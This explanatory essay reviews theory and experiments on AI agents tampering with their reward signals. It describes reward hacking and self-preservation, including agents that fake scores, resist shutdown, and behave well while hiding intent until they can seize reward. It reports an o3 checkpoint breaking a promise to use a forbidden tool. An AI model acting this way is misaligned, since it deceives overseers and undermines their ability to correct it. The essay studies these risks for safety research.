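Heinisch's *Universal agents and utility functions* considers a similar set of agents. A commenter on the post proposed a small game that shows why foresight matters when an agent cannot prevent a change to its rule. The agent sends A or B, then sends A or B again. It knows that a program will replace its payoffs between the two moves.

| Moves | Payoff by the original rule | Payoff by the new rule |
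|---|---|---|
| A, A | 10 | −1 |
| A, B | −1 | 10 |
| B, A | 0 | 0 |
| B, B | 1 | 1 |

An ignorant agent opens with A because it expects to follow with another A and collect 10. Its later self, which uses the new payoffs, sends B instead, producing the worst outcome under the original rule. A current-utility agent predicts this and opens with B. Its later self will then also send B, for a payoff of 1, the best the agent can still get. A future-utility agent opens with A, like the ignorant agent, but does so to collect 10 under the new rule.

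Heinisch also applied the agents to the Simpleton Gambit, a deal that Orseau and Ring devised in companion work. The agent receives the highest possible score from then on, and in exchange becomes a "simpleton" that takes the same default action for ever. LessWrong's *Simpleton Gambit* states that a utility-maximising agent would accept. This is true of some agents, but the statement doesn't specify whose utility the agent maximises. The commenter's current-utility agent would refuse, because its present rule gives a low score to a future in which nobody pursues its present goal.

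Even a future-utility agent might decline to rewrite its rule. In Heinisch's model, it still judges the moment of the change by its old rule, so it weighs a loss now against gains later. Suppose the factory agent can score up to 1 a day and averages 0.95 under its original rule. To rewrite the rule, it must shut down for a day and score 0. It then gains 0.05 on each later day, so the rewrite raises its total only if more than 19 days follow the shutdown. Everitt and colleagues' theorem has no such exception because their agent can switch rules instantly and without loss. Heinisch's third type of agent always makes the change because it judges its whole history by the rule it will have at the end, under which even the shutdown day will count as perfect.

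### How far "always" reaches

Menezes's conclusion therefore holds for an agent that scores a rewrite by the rewritten rule and can carry it out with little effort, but not for intelligent agents in general. Greater intelligence would not change this. A more capable agent that scores rewrites by its current utility function can better predict how a rewrite would change its later behaviour, so it has a better-informed reason to refuse.

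Bach's version is on firmer ground because it mentions a reward function. An agent that pursues reward as an input has reason to seize the input, whichever rule it uses to judge the future. Designers have to get two separate things right, and the factory shows how they combine:

| | Rule about counter readings | Rule about clips |
|---|---|---|
| Judges by its future rule | May tamper with the counter or install an easier rule | Installs an easier rule |
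| Judges by its current rule | Tampers with the counter but keeps its rule | Has no reason to do either, if it can tell clips from reports of clips |

Only the last of these four agents is safe from both kinds of subversion, and only under a demanding condition. A commenter on Heinisch's post complained that it is hard to explain the difference between real and apparent success to a machine that has only sensory data. A current-utility agent will also protect a mistaken rule as firmly as a good one, which is a serious drawback for its designers.

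Defenders of the Lebowski theorem can fairly reply that people who worry about powerful AI often assume engineers will struggle to give a machine the goals they intend, yet may also assume that a chess machine would understand winning well enough to recognise a faked win and refuse to count it. The defenders argue that if engineers can build such a machine, they should also be able to give it a proper concern for safety, and that if they can't, the machine should find a way to cheat long before it does anything drastic.

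The reply leaves out agents whose goal is about the world but is not one that anybody intended, such as Salib's agent that has come to care about bending wire. This agent gains nothing by faking its sensor readings or installing an easier rule, because neither bends any wire. It has no reason to subvert its motivator, even though the motivator gives it the wrong goal. A designer who fails to instil the intended goal may get an agent that fakes its score, but may just as well get one that really pursues a different goal.

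### What learners do when tampering is easy

The theorems describe agents that plan perfectly, but experiments with real learning programs show that an agent can subvert its motivator with much less intelligence than the word "superintelligent" in Bach's joke suggests.

Africa and Ting trained two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, on three tasks: judging whether film reviews were positive, single-digit arithmetic, and summarising news articles in one sentence. In one version of the training, each model graded its own answer and received that grade as its reward. In another, it graded itself but received a reward based on its true accuracy. A third version had no self-grading.

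When Llama's reward for summarising was the grade it gave itself, the reward rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy stayed at about 0.05. With outside grading, both were about 0.20. The models inflated their grades most on tasks where quality was hardest to judge. The gap between grade and accuracy reached about 0.92 for summaries but only about 0.20 for film reviews. Part of the gap for summaries was ordinary overconfidence, because the models overrated their summaries by about 0.55 even when their grades didn't affect the reward. We can attribute the rest to their control of the reward.

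A model could produce these results without deciding to cheat. Training strengthens whatever came before a high reward, and a high reward always followed a high grade. Mistral also inflated its grades, but it still got 75 percent of the arithmetic right. It therefore doesn't fit the second position, which requires an agent that both tampers and stops working.

An experiment in *Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026) separates these two steps in a simpler learner. The agent had to find a key, open a door and reach a goal in small grid worlds. It earned a reward for finishing, and it also had three artificial "needs": to see new views, to pick things up and to open doors. These needs grew over time, and the agent earned a reward whenever it reduced them. Metoyer then added an action that set all three needs to zero at once, so the agent could earn that reward without doing any of the things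 it needed to do.

This bonus has a strict limit. If D₀ is the total need at the start and D₁, D₂ and so on are the totals after each step, then the rewards for relief over an attempt of T steps add up to

(D₀ − D₁) + (D₁ − D₂) + … + (Dₜ₋₁ − Dₜ), where t = T

All the terms in the middle cancel, leaving the need at the start minus the need at the end. In Metoyer's worlds the starting need was 0.75, so tampering could earn at most 0.75 in one attempt. Metoyer checked 200 layouts of each world and found that an agent could always score higher by finishing the task. With the tamper action available, the best plan he found scored at least 1.46 on every layout. In that plan, the agent pressed the button once or twice and still reached the goal.

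The learners did not do this. In the first world, they solved the task in only 2 of 80 training runs with the tamper action, compared with 71 of 80 without it. In a second world, they solved it in 0 of 20 runs with the action and 20 of 20 without it. With the action available, their behaviour remained close to random. When Metoyer subtracted 0.1 points for each press, the learners solved the first task in every run, but when he subtracted only 0.01, they solved it in 3 of 20.

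These agents failed at the task because an easy bonus kept them from learning it, although they would have scored higher by finishing. A better planner would have tampered and then gone on to the goal. Metoyer's result is therefore evidence against both the hope that only a superintelligence will tamper and the idea that a more capable agent must abandon its task. Whether an agent has reason to continue after tampering depends on whether the task can still add to its reward. In Africa and Ting's theorem, the task can add nothing because tampering already yields the maximum reward. In Metoyer's worlds, the button could not supply the reward for reaching the goal, so the agent still had to reach it to get that reward.

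### Improving in order to subvert

According to the second position, an agent that can fake its score has no use for greater intelligence, so it will subvert its motivator instead of improving itself. This is plausible when the motivator is easy to reach. Eurisko, with very modest abilities, rewrote its standards overnight and then did nothing. But if the motivator is protected, an agent that wants to reach it may first have to become more capable.

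Suppose the factory agent scores the counter's reading rather than the clips themselves, and the counter is protected by security that the agent can't yet defeat. Each upgrade again takes ten days and multiplies output by 1.5. After enough upgrades, say four, the agent can open the counter and add 1,000 clips a day to the total without making any. The 100-day agent then has 60 days left and can record 60,000 clips, compared with at most 513 if it leaves the counter alone.

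The prospect of tampering can justify upgrades that honest work would not. The 100-day agent makes seven or eight upgrades if it works honestly. If it needs nine to open the counter, it will make nine, because the last ten days will then bring in 10,000. The 20-day agent never upgrades for the sake of clips, but if one upgrade opens the counter, it expects 10,000 and starts upgrading at once. The agent gives up and makes clips only if the security is so good that it would run out of time. Short of that, better security means more self-improvement before the tampering begins, and Menezes concluded that protecting the scoring rule can make an AI more dangerous.

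AIXI, an idealised reward-maximising agent with unlimited computing power, has a similar future. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* refers to its "eventual degeneration into reward hijacking". Since this degeneration is only "eventual", such an agent may first spend a long time doing its tasks well and becoming more capable, because that is the best way to earn reward until it can take control of the source of the reward.

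Ordinary engineering also makes tampering harder. If an AI fakes its score at an early stage, the company gets no useful work out of it, so the company closes the loophole and tries again. Each repair removes an easy way to tamper, and the systems that become highly capable are the ones for which tampering is hard. The Lebowski theorem would then offer little protection when people most want it, since the developers would already have removed the shortcuts that might have stopped the AI sooner.

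The early behaviour of such an agent would not reveal its plan to subvert its motivator either. In the example with four upgrades, the agent that plans to open the counter and the agent that plans to make clips behave identically for the first 40 days.

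## What an agent does once it has subverted its motivator

On day 41, the factory agent that plans to make clips starts making them, while the other opens the counter and sets it to add 1,000 clips a day. The agent that changed the counter needs nothing more from the factory for the remaining 60 days. According to the second position, this agent now goes idle, because no work could raise its score. The rival answer is that it uses its abilities to keep people away from the counter.

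Neither answer expects the agent to care about making clips any more. They disagree about whether it still has something to gain.

### Why a perfect score may not be enough

Menezes's puzzle program stops acting because its new rule returns infinity. A small chance of an infinite score is worth as much as a guaranteed one, so no precaution can improve the program's prospects. If an agent instead gets at most 1 per step, its total depends on how many steps it gets, and somebody can cut them short by switching the agent off or repairing the signal. This is why the chess program of Everitt and colleagues still has to guard its new utility function.

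The agent's behavior also depends on which rule it uses to judge the future. A future-utility agent that has installed "always 1" would lose utility if people restored the old rule, because it would judge the later moments by that old rule. A current-utility agent that ended up with "always 1" by accident would score every future 1, including one in which people have replaced the rule. It would therefore have no reason to resist them and would be inert.

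### An agent that acts only to survive

In the delusion-box examples so far, nobody could alter the agent. Ring and Orseau went on to consider an environment that can read and rewrite the agent's program. They defined a survival agent, which scores 1 at each step where its program is still the original one and 0 otherwise. They then argued that a reward-driven agent with a delusion box behaves exactly like this survival agent, under some special conditions:

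- The agent's program can take only two forms, the original and a "simpleton" that repeats one action for ever and makes the box report a reward of 0.
- The box can fake the reward while letting through all other information, including what the true reward would have been.
- The agent already knows how its environment works, always acts optimally, and looks as far ahead as the survival agent does.

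The argument has two steps.

1. If the original program is intact, the agent makes the box report 1, because no other setting is better. The reward is therefore 1.
2. If the reward is 1, the original program must be intact, because the simpleton would have made the box report 0.

The reward-driven agent therefore gets 1 at exactly the steps where the survival agent does. Both maximise the same thing, so they make the same choices.

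The argument depends largely on the replacement program being the simpleton. If people could instead install a program that left the box reporting 1, the reward-driven agent would have no objection, but the survival agent would resist. If they closed the box and made the agent earn 0.5 a step without it, the agent would lose half its reward instead of all of it, and would have a weaker reason to resist. Ring and Orseau thought that real reward-driven agents could behave like survival agents "under reasonable circumstances", and that learning agents would come to do so in the limit. Both claims are plausible, but the argument doesn't establish either of them.

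An agent that acts only to survive may be timid rather than aggressive. Ring and Orseau's survival agent benefits from learning about its environment, but it can become too cautious to do so. In one of their examples, the environment deletes the agent's program for one step whenever the agent takes a certain action. Once the agent assigns this a high enough probability, it never tries the action again, even if the danger has passed.

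Agents that must blind themselves to use the box have a harder choice. A goal-seeking agent might first try to make itself safe, which Ring and Orseau suggest it could do by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating. A prediction-seeking agent loses points whenever it looks outside and sees something unexpected, so it may stay in the box and fail to notice somebody reaching for the switch.

### The case for taking control

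Ring and Orseau gave their agents the box, but Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argued in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that a sufficiently advanced agent would work out for itself that it could seize its reward. Cohen explained the argument in *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea.

In one thought experiment, a magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 for how good the world is. A camera reads the number and passes it to the agent as its reward. The designers hope that the agent will learn to improve the world, but two hypotheses explain its past rewards equally well. The reward may depend on the number on the box or on the number the camera sees. The agent can test this by holding a sheet of paper with a different number in front of the camera. The reward matches the paper, so the agent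 abandons the first hypothesis. No test could refute the second, because every reward reaches the agent through the camera.

The designers could try holding up the paper themselves during training and pressing a button to mark those rewards as not counting. The second hypothesis would then become "the number the camera sees, unless somebody presses the button", which still fits everything the agent has observed. Cohen thought that enough measures like this might make the hypothesis so complicated that the agent never considers it, but he knew of no proof that they would.

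Once the agent believes that reward follows the camera, it does best to control what the camera sees for as long as possible. The interviewer suggested that it could seal itself off and hold up sheets of paper. Cohen replied, "But what if a comet comes?" An agent that maximises reward doesn't share people's aversion to wasting energy unless somebody builds it in. It will build a larger defence if that raises its chance of keeping the reward from 99.9999 to 99.99999 percent. People want some of the same energy to grow food, and Cohen expects them to lose the competition for it.

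The argument depends on six assumptions, and each could fail.

| Assumption | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| 1. The agent forms hypotheses about its unknown environment at least as well as people do | Training may produce an agent that does its tasks without considering where reward comes from |
| 2. It plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the costs and benefits of learning more | Designers could make it pessimistic about untried actions, or keep its behaviour close to that of people |
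| 3. It has no strong built-in bias towards the hypothesis that the designers intend | If it has only ever played chess, "reward comes from winning" is much simpler than any hypothesis about computers |
| 4. It can test the hypotheses cheaply | If it counts only the next few rewards, a test uses up a large share of what it cares about |
| 5. If no theoretical argument rules out an achievement, an agent with enough possible actions can probably manage it | Designers could seal the agent in a room with its operator, which might provide such an argument |
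| 6. It can beat a weaker opponent at a game if winning is possible | Nobody may ever build an agent this capable |

Cohen gave his odds in *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, an essay for a prize competition. He deliberately leaned towards optimism, and considered agents whose builders were not trying to avoid the problem. He gave a 40 percent chance that the second assumption fails for at least 40 percent of such agents, a 30 percent chance that the fourth fails for at least 30 percent, and a 25 percent chance that the third fails for at least 35 percent. He gave only a 5 percent chance that the sixth fails for at least 1 percent. These are one advocate's judgements, but they show where he thinks the argument is weakest. He limited the argument to AI capable of taking over the world, and did not expect merely human-level AI to pose this danger directly.

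Other researchers dispute the first assumption more than Cohen's odds suggest. The AI researcher Alex Turner has argued that reward determines which behaviours survive training, and that the resulting agent need not seek reward. Cohen replied that an agent facing one unfamiliar video game after another has to treat the score as evidence of what it should do, so it must form hypotheses about where the score comes from. He expects the agent to find the same strategy useful elsewhere. His reply is convincing for agents that have to keep discovering new goals, but less so for an agent that has learned a stable set of tasks and never needs to work out what counts as success.

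The interviewer also objected that changing a line of one's own code must be easier than taking over the world. Cohen agreed but said it would not be enough, because people would notice and shut the agent down. The agent could also try to erase its memory of low rewards, or edit its predictions so that it expects never to be stopped. But it has to use its present predictions to decide whether to make the edit, and according to those, people could switch it off just as easily afterwards.

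Other AIs might not provide much protection. Cohen argued that if they too would seize their rewards given the chance, a more advanced agent could offer to secure their rewards along with its own, and they would have no reason to refuse. This is a good objection to using reward-maximising agents as guards, but it doesn't apply to guards that want something the agent can't offer.

### Before any tampering takes place

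Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, argue that the trouble can start much earlier. Their analogy is a bear cub that does tricks for fish. When it grows into an adult grizzly, it realises that it can take the fish from the trainer's hands, and the tricks stop. For an AI, the reasoning goes like this:

1. People watch the AI closely in training, so it has no chance to tamper. But a capable AI can work out that it got each of its past rewards when a high value went into a certain place in a computer's memory.
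2. If it could write to that place itself, it would get the maximum reward at every step, instead of only when it fulfils a request.
3. If people noticed, they would switch it off or undo the tampering.
4. It therefore does best to behave well, hide its intentions and gather power until it can tamper safely.

The prospect of tampering with its motivator later gives the AI a reason to preserve itself and deceive people while the motivator still works as the designers intended.

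Suppose, as a rough example, that honest work earns the agent 0.5 a step, with a 0.1 percent chance per step that people replace it anyway. If the agent tampers now, it gets 1 a step but faces a 10 percent chance per step that people catch and stop it. If it works honestly for 200 steps first, it becomes strong enough to tamper at only the original risk of 0.1 percent per step.

| Plan | Expected total without discounting | Expected total with γ = 0.9 |
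|---|---|---|
| Tamper now | 10 | 5.26 |
| Never tamper | 500 | 4.96 |
| Wait 200 steps, then tamper | 909 | 4.96 |

The impatient agent is much easier to catch than the patient one because it tampers immediately. The patient agent waits, and for 200 steps nobody can tell it from an honest agent.

Bengio and colleagues rely on the 2022 paper for the claim that tampering is optimal, and Cohen is an author of both papers. The later paper therefore extends the argument but does not independently confirm it. Bengio and colleagues call the takeover scenario speculative and accept that current AI may be unable to carry it out. They also cite experiments in which advanced models managed weak forms of reward tampering in situations researchers had set up. Those experiments show that the models have some ability to tamper, but not that they would wait for a safe moment to do it.

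### What a defence is worth

Suppose a subverted agent gets 1 at every step until somebody stops it, and the chance of being stopped is q per step. It then expects a total of

1/(1 − γ(1 − q))

If the agent doesn't discount, γ is 1 and the total is 1/q. The table shows what the agent gains by making itself harder to stop. The last row covers the factory agent, which doesn't discount but has only 60 days left.

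| How the agent counts the future | 1% risk per step | 0.1% risk per step | No risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| No discounting, no end date | 100 | 1,000 | Unlimited |
| γ = 0.99 | 50.3 | 91.0 | 100 |
| γ = 0.9 | 9.17 | 9.91 | 10 |
| 60 steps left | 45.3 | 58.3 | 60 |

The same defence multiplies the expected total of the agent that doesn't discount by ten, but raises that of the agent with γ = 0.9 by only 8 percent. If the agents get no reward while they build the defence and still face the 1 percent risk, the agent that doesn't discount would spend up to 229 steps building it. The agent with γ = 0.9 would not spend even one, because that would lower its expected total from 9.17 to 8.83.

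Attempting a defence can also be dangerous for the agent. If people would stop it at once after a failed attempt, the patient agent will try if its chance of success is above 10 percent, while the impatient agent needs a chance of about 93 percent.

A short horizon is much less protection if the agent loses no reward by defending itself. The fake reward may keep arriving while the agent builds its defences, and Cohen's point about energy is that using the materials may not reduce that reward either. The agent with γ = 0.9 then gains 0.74 by defending itself, which is small but enough to make it choose defence.

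All of this assumes that being stopped is a loss. Normally, adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change what an agent does. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, found that this is not true of some agents that can die. The probabilities these agents assign to their next observation can add up to less than 1, and the paper treats the shortfall as the probability that the agent is dead and observes nothing. Such an agent behaves as if death were a permanent state with a reward of 0, although nobody gave it that value. Martin and colleagues proved that an agent that knows its environment avoids certain death if its rewards are never negative, and seeks death if they are always negative.

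If the subverted agent's rewards range from −1 to 0 instead of from 0 to 1, the most it can get by tampering is 0 per step, which is also what it gets when switched off. Its expected total is 0 whatever the risk of being switched off, so it gains nothing by defending itself against that. It would still prefer not to be returned to its original task at, say, −0.5 per step, but it could avoid that by switching itself off. This agent can be as intelligent and patient as the dangerous one with rewards from 0 to 1.

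Martin and colleagues also showed that an agent that learns about its environment can become too confident that it will survive. The longer it survives, the lower it estimates its risk of dying on its present course, and this estimate approaches zero whatever the real danger. It may therefore neglect its defences, though it can still expect to die if it changes course.

The difference between the inert agent and the dangerous one therefore depends mostly on how much the agent loses by being stopped and how long its horizon is, rather than on its intelligence. An agent that loses nothing by being stopped has no reason to prevent it. If it loses something but has a short horizon, it will defend itself only when doing so takes few resources and little risk. An agent with a long horizon and much to lose will defend itself even when that takes many resources and the odds are poor. Intelligence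 still matters because it improves those odds, which is the subject of Cohen's last two assumptions.

An agent whose rule is about real clips has no reason to fake its score, but *Superintelligence and wireheading* suggests that one of its parts might do so anyway. Suppose one module rates plans and another picks the plan with the highest rating. If the picking module becomes very good at predicting ratings, it might choose plans that rewire the rating module, and then protect the result. A commenter asked why anybody would train the picking module to raise future ratings instead of making the current choice well. This is a strong objection, because a module trained only to make the current choice well would have no reason to protect future ratings.

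### Would defence restart self-improvement?

The factory agent originally improved itself to reach the counter. With 60 days left, it might consider another ten-day upgrade that would cut its daily risk of being stopped from 1 percent to 0.1 percent. Without the upgrade, it expects to record about 45,300 clips. If the counter has to stand still during the upgrade, it expects only about 44,100, so it doesn't upgrade. If the counter keeps running, it expects about 53,700, so it starts improving itself again even though it will never make another clip.

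Bengio and colleagues expect capable agents with almost any goal to seek self-improvement. Their argument is the same as Omohundro's and has the same exceptions, so it does not establish that an agent that has subverted its motivator will keep improving itself.

Ring and Orseau's survival agent would refuse to upgrade its own program, because it scores 1 only while that program is exactly the original. A reward-driven agent would accept a better program that kept the reward at 1. The equivalence between the two agents holds only because its conditions allow no program except the original and the simpleton, which rules out improvement.

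Cohen gave a better reason to expect caution. He argued that once an agent is almost certain of its reward, doing something new to its own computer isn't worth the risk, because a mistake could ruin everything. A calculation supports this if the agent discounts the future. With γ = 0.99, an agent will accept up to a 45 percent chance of destroying itself to cut its risk per step from 1 percent to 0.1 percent. It will accept only about 8 percent to cut the risk from 0.1 to 0.01 percent, and less than 1 percent for the next tenfold cut. An agent that doesn't discount and has no end date never becomes cautious in this way, because each tenfold cut in risk multiplies its expected total reward by ten. It will accept up to a 90 percent chance of destroying itself for each cut.

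A cautious agent could leave its own program unchanged and build helpers to guard itself. Cohen expects advanced agents to create such helpers. But this raises Salib's problem again, because a helper strong enough to guard the signal may also be strong enough to seize it.

Experiments so far provide little evidence about any of this. Nothing in the grid worlds that Metoyer used could switch the learners off, so they had nothing to defend against. The arguments suggest that an agent that discounts the future would improve itself until it was fairly secure, then become increasingly reluctant to change itself. That reluctance might not last if people kept building more capable systems, because each new system could make the agent easier to stop. The agent would then have to improve itself again or prevent people from building such systems.

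## Finding out what a trained model is motivated by

Theorists have described agents that seize their reward signal and then guard it, but those agents pursue reward because the theorists gave them that goal. Developers of language models can't specify a goal so directly. Training might produce an agent that pursues the reward signal, one that pursues the task, or something harder to describe.

### Reward as a cause and reward as a goal

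Alex Turner, who disputes Cohen's first assumption, argued in 2022 that reward shapes the computations a model learns and usually doesn't become its goal. He imagined people training a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever the robot was computing at the time, such as how to recognise rubbish, pick it up and carry it, and none of those computations is about the button.

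Suppose the robot later learns what the button does. If it pressed the button itself, it would strengthen its habit of pressing buttons, and a robot with that habit would leave the rubbish on the floor. A robot that cares about rubbish therefore has a reason not to press it. A current-utility agent refuses to rewrite its rule for the same reason, though nobody wrote the robot's rule.

The training method that Africa and Ting used in their self-grading experiment, called REINFORCE, shows how reward can change a model that never thinks about reward. Each round has three steps:

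1. The model writes an answer and then a grade for it.
2. The training program takes the reward and subtracts a running average of earlier rewards.
3. If the difference is positive, the program adjusts the parameters so that the model becomes more likely to write the same things again. If it is negative, the model becomes less likely to do so.

Suppose a model's reward is the grade it gives its own summary, and the running average is 0.7. Training uses the difference from that average, which is +0.2 for a grade of 0.9 and −0.2 for a grade of 0.5, so high grades become more common and low grades rarer. After 500 such rounds, the Llama model was giving its poor summaries nearly full marks. In the theory, an agent receives its reward as an input and can plan to get more of it. Here a training process outside the model uses the reward to adjust its parameters, so the high marks could be just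 a habit. Africa and Ting didn't test what their models would do if the models came to believe that something else earned the reward, so we can't tell whether the high marks reflect a habit or a goal.

Turner had several answers to the common objection that training keeps whatever earns the most reward and so must eventually produce a model that pursues reward. Evolution selected people for passing on their genes, yet few people make that their aim. Selection for reward is also selection for anything that always comes with it. If the robot gets a reward only when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object in the room, training favours seeking red objects just as strongly as seeking reward. Finally, the theorems that guarantee a learner will find the best policy for its reward assume conditions that real training doesn't meet, such as trying every action. A robot that tried every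 action would soon destroy itself, and one that never presses the button never gets reinforced for pressing it.

The point about red objects holds only when the reward matches how well the task was done. Real graders sometimes give high marks to bad work. When they do, training will favour a model that aims at high marks over one that aims at good work, because the first will get more reward.

In 2022, Turner saw no more reason to expect a model to think about reward early in training than to think about the colour of the walls. In 2025, he conceded that he had not understood how a language model's first stage of training, on huge amounts of text, could change this. A model that has read about graders can think about them from the start of reinforcement learning, which may strengthen those thoughts. He concluded that the question was empirical.

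### The parallel with brains

Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI, reached a similar view from neuroscience. In his account, one part of the brain proposes thoughts and plans, and another rates them based on experience. When something pleasant happens, the brain credits whatever the person is thinking about at that moment, and later plans that involve it seem more attractive.

Byrnes has never taken cocaine. He knows it would give him intense feelings, but the thought of taking it leaves him more or less unmoved, because his ratings respond much more to first-hand experience than to reading. He therefore judges the idea of taking it by his current ratings, even though he can predict that the experience would change them, as it does in people who become addicted.

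He distinguishes a weak desire for reward, which other desires can outweigh, from a strong one that overrides everything else. A brain-like AI should easily avoid the strong desire, because it only needs to have learned to value one other thing. The weak desire is hard to prevent, since an AI that understands its own reward will probably come to associate that reward with good experiences.

Even a weak desire could matter if tampering is easy. Suppose the factory agent cares almost entirely about clips but slightly about the counter's reading. It won't stop the machines to open the counter, but it will raise the reading if it can do so without losing a clip.

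Byrnes also pointed out a dilemma for designers. Training has to adjust the AI's ratings to fit the reward signal, or the AI will never acquire the goals its designers intend. But if the ratings came to match the signal perfectly in every situation, the AI would give seizing the signal a rating as high as the reward it would produce. Designers would have to stop the adjustment before the match was complete, and it's unclear how they would know when.

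### The same training, different results

Knowing the reward rule and the starting model may not be enough to predict what training produces. In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, Zhong (2026) trained Qwen3.5-2B, a small model from Alibaba, on 2,400 prompts that were mostly about the model itself. After each answer, the model chose its own reward from 0 to 9, without being given any criteria. Zhong ran this training 60 times, with the same prompts in the same order, and got a different character each time. Some models claimed to have feelings, one became a Party loyalist, and another produced strings of hyphenated nonsense. One learned to praise its own answer as worth "a full Band 10/10".

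A likely reason is that small early differences grow. Training reinforces a strategy that the model happens to try early, so the model tries it more often and training reinforces it again. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* calls this "rich-get-richer dynamics", in which the strategies a model explores first can determine what it eventually learns.

Zhong calls the experiment a toy project, and it probably exaggerates the effect, because the model that sets the reward changes along with the model that earns it. A fixed grader would keep different runs more similar. But a grader scores only outputs, and two models can give the same outputs for different reasons, so finding out what motivates a trained model requires testing the model itself.

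### A test that changes what the model believes

A model motivated to please its grader and one motivated to do what its developers intend behave identically whenever the grader rewards what the developers intend. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) distinguished the two motivations by changing what a model believes its grader rewards.

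One way to find out what motivates a trained model is to state the grader's preference in the prompt, but a capable model may suspect a test. In one transcript, a model reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that, so its answer looked like obedience even though it was seeking reward. Reading a model's reasoning isn't enough either, because a model can act on a belief without mentioning it.

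The researchers instead trained the belief into the model, using a method called synthetic document fine-tuning:

1. They described a fictional world in which two parties disagree. For example, OpenAI's automatic grader gives higher marks to code with double quotation marks, while OpenAI's leadership wants single ones.
2. A language model turned the description into about 4,600 documents for each party, including news articles, internal memos and academic papers.
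3. They trained one copy of the model on these documents, and a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
4. They gave both copies the same programming tasks and compared the code.

The documents described what each party preferred and never how an AI behaved, so the model couldn't simply copy the behaviour it had read about. The measure of reward-seeking is

rate of double quotes when the grader prefers them − rate when the grader prefers single quotes

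If the first copy uses double quotes in 70 percent of its programs and the second in 20 percent, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. A negative gap would mean that the model follows the leadership over the grader.

The documents have to describe what a second party wants as well. In early trials, the researchers changed beliefs about only one party, and models guessed that the others agreed with it. For instance, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law required a certain style and concluded that the leadership must want it too. Similarly, a model that learns only that its grader likes double quotes may use them because it assumes its users like them as well. Documents in which the grader and the users disagree rule out that explanation.

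The study covered three harmless choices of programming style and four parties: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and, for comparison, a fictional European law. For most results, it measured the gap in log-odds instead of percentage points. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. A rise from 90 to 99 percent is nine points, but it takes the odds from 9 to 99. Measuring in log-odds captures this, so a change is still visible in a model that already does something nearly all the time.

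### What changed during o3's training

Højmark and colleagues applied the test to four checkpoints (copies saved partway through training) of o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI. The checkpoints came from a stretch of reinforcement learning meant to increase o3's abilities, before it had any safety training. The researchers made 36 fine-tuned versions of each checkpoint, to cover every style, every pair of parties and both directions, and ran them on 14 sets of programming tasks.

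On average, the checkpoints increasingly sided with the grader as training went on, whichever party opposed it. The gaps between the other parties changed comparatively little. If later checkpoints sided with the grader more only because they were better at absorbing documents, those gaps should have grown as well.

The researchers then replaced quotation marks with honesty. In one set of documents, the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs, while the leadership demands honesty. The other set reverses this. In the test, a supervisor makes the model promise not to use a certain editing tool, but the model can't finish its programming task without it. The table shows how often the model broke its promise:

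| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

When the model believed the grader rewarded finishing, its odds of breaking its promise were about twice as high at the early checkpoint and nearly 70 times as high at the late checkpoint.

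The 9 percent is less reassuring than it looks, because the late checkpoint's honesty depended on what it thought would score well. In that version, the documents say that the leadership wants the task finished, so the model went against what it believed its developers wanted by keeping its promise. A model that simply obeyed the leadership would have broken few promises in the first column and many in the second. The late checkpoint followed the grader in both versions.

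The late checkpoint already broke its promise about 87 percent of the time before it read any documents, so the belief that finishing earned rewards didn't make it noticeably more dishonest. The belief that honesty earned rewards did change its behaviour. On the early checkpoint, both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking well below its original level. The researchers suspect that reading thousands of documents about honesty makes any model think of honesty more often.

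In one transcript, which the researchers picked because it was striking, the late checkpoint recalled that the leadership treated a broken commitment as a failure even if the task succeeded. It then reasoned that the grader would run the tests and fail unfinished work. It promised never to use the tool, then used it. The gap was also small for the early checkpoint and large for the late one in a second test, where the model could avoid bad consequences only by falsifying reports to a regulator.

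The late checkpoint changed its behaviour after only reading about rewards. This can be reconciled with Byrnes's remark about cocaine, because reading can change how someone pursues a desire they already have. A person who has never used cocaine will probably ignore a rumour about where to buy it, while an addict may act on it at once. The early checkpoint was more like the person who had never used cocaine, and the late one was more like the addict. On this interpretation, the documents revealed a tendency that earlier training had produced.

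### How far to trust the measurement

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI: one to please users, one the grader and one the leadership. On short programming tasks, the test correctly identified whom each version had learned to please. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users slightly favoured the grader. The researchers attribute this to that version's training, which had to overcome the original model's preference for the grader. Their explanation is plausible, but it means the test can miss a weakly learned preference.

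Two models trained by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, provided a more independent check. They had learned to pass programming tasks by editing the tests. For one of the style choices, this training raised the average gap in the grader's favour from 33 to 86 points in gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Redwood already had the impression that gpt-oss-120b took to cheating more readily. The documents never mentioned editing tests, so the models had probably learned something broader than that.

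The evidence for a trend during training is narrower, because it comes from one training run. On two of the four main sets of tasks, the gap grew only for some pairs of parties. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to replicate the effect and failed, using Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

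That result is evidence against the idea that any such training quickly produces a reward-seeker. It is weaker evidence about o3, because Højmark and colleagues had to refine their documents and training recipe extensively before the method worked reliably. They warn that a null result in a new model could mean either that the model is not a reward-seeker or that the test does not suit it. The models and their training also differ, so a real effect in one may not appear in the other.

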